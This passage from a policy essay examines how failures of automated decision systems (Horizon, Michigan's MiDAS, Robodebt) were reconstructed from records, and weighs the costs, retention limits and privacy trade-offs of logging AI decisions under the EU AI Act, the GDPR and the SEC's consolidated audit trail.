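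Horizon had a good archive by ordinary standards. Fujitsu stored the data from every branch counter and sealed them so that later changes could be detected. Subpostmasters had no access to the archive. The Post Office could request extracts, but its contract included only a limited number each year and it had to pay for more, and in many prosecutions it never requested any. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*, holding that failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court.

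Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors and a ticket for each reported incident. Defendants needed these records most, because they could show that other branches had suffered the same unexplained loss, but most defendants didn't know they existed. In October 2010 a Post Office lawyer received a Fujitsu note about a bug affecting dozens of branches, three days before the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmistress accused of stealing about £75,000. The defence did not get the note, and Misra went to prison while pregnant. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon than the one behind her shortfall, so it wouldn't have explained her loss, but it would have undermined the prosecution's claim that the system was reliable.

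Even the extracts could mislead. In 2013 a Post Office analyst, Helen Rose, looked into a reversed payment of £76.09 at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire. The data the Post Office normally used suggested that the subpostmaster had reversed it. Only Fujitsu's fuller data made clear that Horizon had reversed it automatically after losing its connection. Rose warned that the Post Office was relying on the same kind of data in prosecutions.

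The worst gap concerned remote access. For years the Post Office denied that anyone could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In *Bates v Post Office*, a civil claim by 555 subpostmasters, the High Court found in December 2019 that Fujitsu's staff could do so. In the original version of Horizon, they could insert transactions that appeared to come from the branch's own counter. In the later version, some staff had accounts that could change the central database. Until July 2015 the logs recorded when those users signed in and out, but not what they did while signed in.

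The seal on the archive could therefore show that nobody had altered an entry after Fujitsu stored it, but not that the subpostmaster had made the entry. AI agents that act under an employee's account create the same ambiguity about who acted.

A reliable public account emerged about twenty years after the first installations. The sixth question remains open for many branches because nobody has established which error, if any, caused a given shortfall. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions as a group in May 2024 without investigating what caused the individual shortfalls.

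### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made Horizon harder to challenge. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997. It thought the section served no useful purpose, partly because most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed the section with effect from April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

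Courts then relied on an older common-law presumption that mechanical devices such as traffic lights were in working order, and extended it to computers. A defendant can rebut the presumption by pointing to evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then prove that the system worked. But the evidence of faults in Horizon was in Fujitsu's error log. The Law Commission's premise was also wrong for Horizon, whose errors were often invisible at the time and later looked like dishonesty.

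Restoring section 69 probably wouldn't have saved the subpostmasters. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills were working, and a Post Office manager could have given similar evidence about Horizon. *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (Marshall and colleagues, 2021) more usefully proposed that a party relying on a computer system should first disclose its known errors and how the organisation handles them. That would have exposed the error log, but it still depends on an honest prosecutor, and the Post Office was already breaking its disclosure duties.

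From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reform. It wanted to distinguish software-generated evidence from routine digital material, such as text messages and photographs, so that a new test wouldn't burden nearly every trial. By early December 2026, no replacement appeared to be in force.

Any reform based only on whether the computer was "working properly" will suit AI badly. A language model that leaves a letter out of a summary hasn't malfunctioned in the way Horizon did, because summarising involves leaving things out. It is more useful to measure how often the model omits something important, which requires stored inputs and outputs from many cases.

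### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency switched to a system called MiDAS, which could issue fraud accusations without anyone reviewing the case. It sometimes took the wages an employer had reported for a quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would therefore appear to have earned wages while claiming. MiDAS sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was up to four times the money in dispute, on top of repayment.

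The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed them. In an early batch of 22,427, 93% were wrong. The complete review, which ended in 2017, covered 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone, and 85% of them were wrong. Of the 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

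Reconstruction went fairly well here because the agency still had the claims, wage reports and questionnaires, and could decide each case again. A claimant could contest their own finding, but only the agency could review all the cases and see that most of the findings were wrong.

The figures don't establish that human involvement halved the error rate. The cases that reached staff may already have been different, and "some part" could mean anything from a full investigation to a click. The fifth question therefore remained unanswered for more than 22,000 findings. In any case, a 44% error rate with people involved is poor evidence that human review works as a safeguard.

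### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made much the same mistake with annual figures. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with yearly income figures from the tax office. If it had no better data, it divided the yearly figure by 26 to estimate each fortnight's earnings.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other half while she is on benefits. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have concealed A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, and to owe the government money. According to the Federal Court, which approved a class settlement in 2021, the scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in debts of this kind against some 433,000 people.

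To disprove a debt, people had to find payslips that could be several years old, though Centrelink, the benefits agency, had at one time advised them to keep payslips for six months. The government had moved the burden of record-keeping to the people least likely to have the records. Some people appealed, and from 2017 tribunal members ruled that income averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't challenge those rulings at a higher level, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions made at the lower level, so other debtors couldn't use them.

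A Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. It could compel witnesses and documents, and the files it obtained showed that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging would not be lawful without new legislation. A minute to the responsible minister in early 2015 mentioned the need for legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards stated that none was needed and didn't describe the averaging. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft. The department also paid the consultancy PwC to review the scheme, and PwC nearly finished a critical report but never delivered it.

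The files contained no satisfactory record of why the warning in the minute did not appear in the cabinet proposal. Witnesses gave incomplete or conflicting accounts years later, and the Commission had to infer much of what had happened. It recommended, among other things, a standard for documenting important decisions and discussions in the public service.

Robodebt's calculations were therefore easy to reconstruct, since anyone with a calculator could repeat them, but it was hard to reconstruct what the officials had done. The decisive act was their choice to run the system, which most logging rules for AI would not capture because they cover only what a system does once it is running.

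### What carries over to AI

| Case | Who could get the main records | Time to a reliable account | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Regulators, exchange by exchange | Five months, with a further cause alleged after five years | How much each trader contributed |
| Knight Capital | The SEC | Fourteen months | Why a technician missed one server |
| Cigna | Cigna, then reporters through a leak | About a year for the press; still in court | What doctors did with individual claims |
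| Horizon | Fujitsu, and the Post Office on request | About twenty years | Which error caused each shortfall |
| Michigan | The agency | Two years after automated findings stopped | What staff contributed |
| Robodebt | Government departments, then the Royal Commission | Eight years from the start | Why officials dropped the legal warning |

Six cases are too few for firm conclusions, but the delays seem to depend more on who controlled the records than on the quality of the records. Horizon's archive was more detailed than anything Michigan had, but the truth took ten times as long to come out because the organisation that controlled access to the archive was prosecuting the people who needed it. The flash crash is the exception. Regulators were willing and able to investigate, but the state of the data delayed them.

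These lessons apply to AI with little change, but the methods investigators used to find causes apply less well. In four of the cases, they could work out what the software would do from its code or rules, even if nobody had kept the output. The SEC didn't need a copy of every order to know what Power Peg does without its counter, and a Robodebt calculation gives the same result every time. If a language model had written summaries for Michigan's caseworkers and nobody had stored them, reviewers could have found that the decisions were wrong but not what the caseworkers had read.

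AI could also make such failures harder to recognise. Averaging produced the same error for everyone with irregular work, so the pattern was obvious once someone looked. If a model leaves out a different document in each case, its errors have much less in common.

### Failures that left no trace

All six failures came to light because something exposed them. Knight's losses were visible within minutes, and the whole market saw the flash crash happen. Cigna's reviews became public because the company timed its doctors and someone showed reporters the figures. An insurer whose doctors were just as quick, but which kept no timings, wouldn't appear in any list like this. It took hundreds of subpostmasters acting together to get the error log into court.

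Case reports make records look more useful than they are, because an investigation that found nothing to examine seldom produces a report. They also can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, since nobody knows how many went unnoticed. The bias is worst for small, scattered errors. If a model omits a letter from the file of one loan applicant in fifty, markets don't react and the applicants never meet. Each gets a refusal that looks like an ordinary judgment about her finances, and the file that could have shown otherwise is gone after the retention period.

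## What keeping the records costs

Storage is the smallest cost of keeping most AI records, though organisations often cite it to defend short retention periods. An organisation also has to pay people to build and maintain the logging, and pay others to find and read the records when a complaint or lawsuit arrives. The people the records describe are also harmed if the data leak or someone misuses them.

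### A million decisions a year

Suppose a large lender decides a million applications a year. If it relies mainly on a scoring model, it might store 5 kilobytes per application, enough for the figures, the score, the model version and the officer's reason. If it uses an AI agent instead, it might store 5 megabytes per application, including the documents the agent read and its calls to other software.

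The consolidated audit trail, the archive of American share and option trading that the SEC ordered after the 2010 flash crash, gives a rough price for keeping records. Its 2025 budget included about $122 million in cloud fees for some 825,000 terabytes of data, according to an SEC order in the Federal Register (2026). That is about $148 per terabyte a year, including computing. An ordinary lender has less bargaining power, so the table uses $300.

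It also assumes that staff cost $40 an hour, that the logging takes a quarter of one engineer's time, and that one applicant in a thousand asks what happened. Answering takes half an hour for a scored application and two hours for an agent run.

| Yearly cost once the archive is full | Scored applications | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, if kept for six months | $0.75 (2.5 gigabytes) | $750 (2.5 terabytes) |
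| Storage, if kept for six years | $9 (30 gigabytes) | $9,000 (30 terabytes) |
| Maintaining the logging | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Answering 1,000 requests | $20,000 | $80,000 |

Staff time is the largest cost in both columns. Keeping agent runs for six years instead of six months costs an extra $8,250 a year, which is less than a cent per application. On these figures, storing prompts and outputs as text seems unlikely to be prohibitively expensive for large public systems, although New Jersey's guidelines warn that it may be.

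The staff figures are guesses, and two hours may be too little. Five megabytes of plain text is more than 800,000 words, though much of it would be repetition because an agent resends its transcript at every step. Storage would cost more if the lender kept screen recordings or the full set of probabilities behind each token. At 50 megabytes a run, storing six years of records would cost $90,000 a year, more than answering requests.

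Lawsuits are far more expensive to answer than individual complaints. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026 in the suit over its claim reviews. At one minute a page, reading them would take about 35,000 hours and cost $1.4 million at $40 an hour, and lawyers charge many times that rate. A company that wants to keep fewer records therefore has a stronger financial argument if it cites the cost of discovery rather than the cost of storage. Good logging reduces the cost of discovery, though, because an employee can find one applicant's records without searching everyone's if each entry includes the application number.

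### The EU's estimate

The official European cost estimate mostly covers documentation. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission, estimated the cost of complying with an early outline of the AI Act. It used a method developed by the German government, which splits a legal duty into small tasks, gives each a standard number of minutes and multiplies the total by an hourly wage. The wage used was €32, the EU average for the information and communication sector.

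The researchers estimated that documents and record-keeping would take 2,231 minutes per system, about 37 hours. The largest items were describing how the finished system works (875 minutes) and protecting confidential information (780). At €32 an hour, the total cost is €1,190. The researchers then added a twentieth of a data officer's time, which costs €3,200 a year and brought the estimate to €4,390. Nearly three-quarters of that figure depends on how many systems one data officer can look after. Companies they consulted thought the wage was too low, and the researchers replied that those companies operated in richer economies than the EU average.

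The €4,390 covers records of how developers built and tested a system but not logs of what it did afterwards, which is a bigger problem for oversight. The cost of data storage appears only as a question in a different table. Renda and colleagues' list of duties the law might impose included giving an affected person "immutable auditable logs" of how the system had performed in her case. Their table of information costs has no separate line for this, and the Act as passed gives her no right to the logs.

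The public argument was about the total cost of all five groups of requirements, which Renda and colleagues estimated at up to €29,277 per system, about 17% of the value of a typical €170,000 system. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, started from the Commission's assessment and estimated a cost of €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years.

Much of the gap comes from what each side counted. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that the critics' figure included a quality-management system, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff had left it out because they believed most AI companies already had one. The two sides also disagreed about how many systems would count as high-risk. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the critics' costs were "largely overstated", since the main duties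 apply only to high-risk systems. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the original study, published a response to the critics' use of its figures. The Commission's point about high-risk systems seems right, but its assumption about quality management is doubtful for a start-up.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments meant to reduce these costs, including one that would let somewhat larger companies (small mid-caps) use the simplified technical documentation already allowed for small firms. In its announcement, the Commission estimated that this and related concessions would save at least €225 million a year. It also argued that, because standards were late, costs would rise if the high-risk rules took effect before companies knew how to comply. That is a fair reason to delay the rules. However, the €225 million figure doesn't measure the cost of logging or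 how much less evidence would exist as a result of the concessions.

### The consolidated audit trail

The consolidated audit trail is the largest case of a regulator ordering an industry to build a log. It tracks each order for a share or listed option in the United States from the time a broker receives it, through every change and transfer, until it is executed or cancelled. The SEC adopted the rule requiring it in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The system began operating in 2020 and replaced the older audit trails in 2022.

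| | SEC's estimate in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Building it | $37.5–65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022, with work unfinished |
| Running it for a year | $36.5–55 million | Nearly $200 million in 2023 |
| Data stored | 29 petabytes | 820–830 petabytes in 2025 |

The SEC mainly blames the growth in trading. The system handled 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, while cloud fees stayed at about $135 million, so the cloud cost per event fell by about 30%. The engineers were getting more efficient, but there was far more data than the SEC had planned for. These figures exclude what brokers spend preparing their reports.

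Control over the budget was a problem too. The stock exchanges and FINRA run the trail and set its budget, and brokers can advise but not vote. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that split the cost equally among the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA. It also let the exchanges and FINRA pass their third on to brokers.

A trade association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued the SEC. In July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC had acted unreasonably (Judge Brasher, 2025, *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*). Earlier plans had required both exchanges and brokers to pay, and the SEC hadn't explained why brokers might now pay everything. The court found that the exchanges would have "little incentive" to control costs they could pass on. It also faulted the SEC for relying on its 2016 economic analysis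 after the costs had multiplied. The SEC had promised to review each fee as it came up, but the court noted that nobody could challenge a decision to let a fee stand. The court did not decide whether the audit trail itself was lawful.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) put a similar model in place in March 2026. CAT LLC, the company owned by the exchanges and FINRA that runs the trail, says the new model adds a provision on passing fees through and doesn't allow billing after March 2028. The opponents sued again, and in July the Eleventh Circuit denied their request to suspend the model while the case is pending, in *American Securities Association v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026).

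The costs have come down. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) totals $147 million, including $77.5 million for cloud hosting and $8.9 million for lawyers. In an earlier version of the budget, CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025), one set of exemptions lowered projected cloud fees from $103.2 million a year to $74.8 million. Some savings came from slower processing and dropping a search tool, and others from deleting evidence.

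The 2016 plan required the operators to keep the trail's data for six years. In September 2025 the SEC granted an exemption that let them move data older than three years to cheap, slow storage and delete it after five. In March 2026 the SEC allowed them to delete most data after three years. CAT LLC estimates that deletion saves $8.8–12 million a year and that cheap storage would have saved $7.2–9.8 million, so deletion saves only about $2 million a year more, or just over 1% of the budget.

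This looks like a poor bargain. The SEC acknowledged in the Federal Register that the time limit for federal securities fraud is generally five years and that investigators use older data. In the bargain's favour, only 2% of requests through one search tool in 2025 concerned trades more than three years old. But requests for old data are likely to come from the investigations that take longest. The CFTC charged Navinder Sarao almost five years after the flash crash, although he traded futures, which the trail doesn't cover. The SEC expects investigators to get older records from brokers and exchanges instead, but brokers have to keep the information they report to the trail for only three years.

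Atkins told the trail's operators in August that he wants the SEC to take over the system and is exploring ways to pay for it from public funds or existing transaction fees (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). The change would probably not be complete until late 2027.

An industry-wide log of AI agents' actions could run into the same problems, because estimates made today would assume today's volume, and agents may soon take far more steps per task. An individual lender's archive is much less exposed to this risk because it is far smaller. The trail holds about 27,000 times as much data as the six-year archive of agent runs in the storage calculation.

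### Personal data and the duty to delete

The audit trail also used to hold customers' names, addresses and dates of birth. In January 2026 the SEC ended their collection and ordered the deletion of those already held, which was expected to save another $7–9 million a year. In a February letter, the House Financial Services Committee (2026) welcomed the limits on personal data but still listed the trail's scope and cybersecurity among members' concerns. The trail still identifies customers by code, so an investigator can see that one person traded through several brokers but has to ask a broker for that person's name.

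European law turns this concern into a general rule. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organisation may keep data that identify people only for as long as its purposes require. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the organisation has to name a purpose, work out how long it lasts, and then delete the data or make them anonymous. A person can also ask for earlier deletion, but the organisation may refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs them for a legal claim.

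Anyone who may have to reconstruct a decision wants to keep everything, because they can't know in advance which details will matter. The letter about parental leave became important only when the applicant complained. A lender could justify keeping her file for as long as she can sue, but it would have more trouble justifying keeping every refused applicant's bank statements permanently in case someone wants to study them.

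The AI Act doesn't settle the conflict between keeping records and protecting personal data. Its six-month minimum for logs applies unless other EU law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. A legal duty to keep data is a good justification under the GDPR, but Article 12 of the Act doesn't specify what a credit-scoring log must contain, so a lender that stores full inputs can't easily claim that the Act required this. A more precise logging duty would therefore also make it easier to comply with privacy law. Renda and colleagues record that companies raised the conflict when the Commission first consulted on AI rules in 2020. In a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) still found that the AI Act and other EU digital laws are well targeted individually but together create "significant regulatory complexity".

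Engineers and lawyers have several ways to reduce the conflict, each with its own cost to an investigator.

| Method | How it protects people | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate storage | Old files leave the lender's working systems, so staff can't use them for marketing or new decisions | Little, if the archive keeps the links between the file, the summary and the score |
| Restricted access | Only named staff can open a file, for a stated reason | Time, and independence if the lender decides who gets in |
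| Pseudonyms | A code replaces the name, and the key is kept elsewhere | Details in free text that someone has to remove; the person's file, if the key is lost |
| Hashes in place of content | The archive holds a fingerprint of each document but not its text | The text itself |

Pseudonyms work better in a table of figures than in a letter. Removing the applicant's name from her letter does little to hide her identity if it still mentions her employer, her street and her child's date of birth. Software that removes all of these may also remove the dates of her leave, which are the evidence she needs. The publishers suing OpenAI had an extreme form of this problem when heavy redaction made a sample of chats unusable. As long as the lender holds the key, the pseudonymised file is still personal data, so the GDPR's time limit still applies.

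A hash can also reveal the value it was meant to hide. If credit scores run from 300 to 850, there are only 551 possible scores, so anyone who obtains a plain hash of the woman's score can hash all 551 and see which one matches. The lender can prevent this by adding a secret value to the score before hashing it, but it then has to store that value for as long as it wants to check the hash. A hash also helps her only if someone still has the document. She has her letter, but she never had a copy of the summary, so the summary's hash is useless to her unless the lender kept the text.

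The lender should probably keep the full content in a separate, restricted archive for as long as the applicant can bring a claim, and only hashes and basic facts after that. By then, she could use very little of the deleted content in court. Deletion does limit research into whether the lender treated parents worse over many years, unless the lender produces anonymous statistics before deleting the content.

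### Leaks and monitoring

With a million applicants a year, a six-month archive holds files on about 500,000 people and a six-year archive holds files on six million. The longer period adds less than a cent per application to the storage bill, but a thief who copies the archive gets the bank statements of twelve times as many people. The risk of theft is a much better argument for deletion than the price of storage. AI logs can also be easier to steal than the records they copy. A prompt may copy a medical file from a well-guarded hospital system into a log that engineers use to fix faults, and an agent's log may contain passwords for other systems.

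The officer in the loan case has privacy interests too. Answering the fifth question, what the person did with the output, requires recording someone at work. A log that shows which pages he opened and for how long would help the applicant, but a manager could also use it to rank officers by speed. Cigna timed its doctors for much the same purpose. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

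Monitoring can also make the evidence less reliable. If officers learn that the lender times their reviews, some will leave a file open while they do something else, and the log will make the review look careful. A rule that managers may open these logs only for a complaint or an audit would reduce the temptation and be fairer to the officers. But it would also stop a lender from noticing, before anyone complained, that an officer approves or refuses every case in four seconds. Regular checks of group averages, without names, would catch some of this.

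### Small organisations

A small lender pays nearly as much as a large one to set up logging but spreads the cost over fewer decisions. If record-keeping costs €4,390 per system, a lender with a million applications pays less than half a cent for each, while one with 2,000 pays about €2.20. The consultancy Intellera (2022) criticised the 2021 study for treating compliance costs as a fixed proportion of the AI market's value, as if every company were operating at break-even. It modelled a small-to-medium provider separately.

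Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that a quality-management system would cut an average small firm's profit by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a margin of 10%, which implies a cost of about €400,000. On the same assumptions, the study's figure for documents and record-keeping would be less than 0.5% of the firm's profit. His complaint may be fair about the Act as a whole, but it is a weak argument against keeping records.

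Large developers have less reason to complain about the cost. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with Parliament's proposed rules for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. A small company that builds a product on such a model has no comparable budget to cover its own compliance costs.

The usual reply is that the law can scale duties to risk. The AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, and New Jersey's example schedule sets a retention period for prompts of one or seven years, depending on the harm a system could do. This helps a small shop whose chatbot answers questions about opening hours, but not a small lender, whose refusals can hurt applicants as much as a large bank's. Exempting the lender because of its size would leave its customers with less evidence than the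 bank's customers have.

The small lender's duty should be simple. Saving the application, the summary, the score and both version numbers in the loan file needs no special software, and would have preserved most of what the refused applicant was missing. Suppliers could do the rest more cheaply, because they can build logging into a product once and spread the cost over all their customers. A small lender on its own can't make a supplier do this, so the duty to build the logging has to fall on the supplier.
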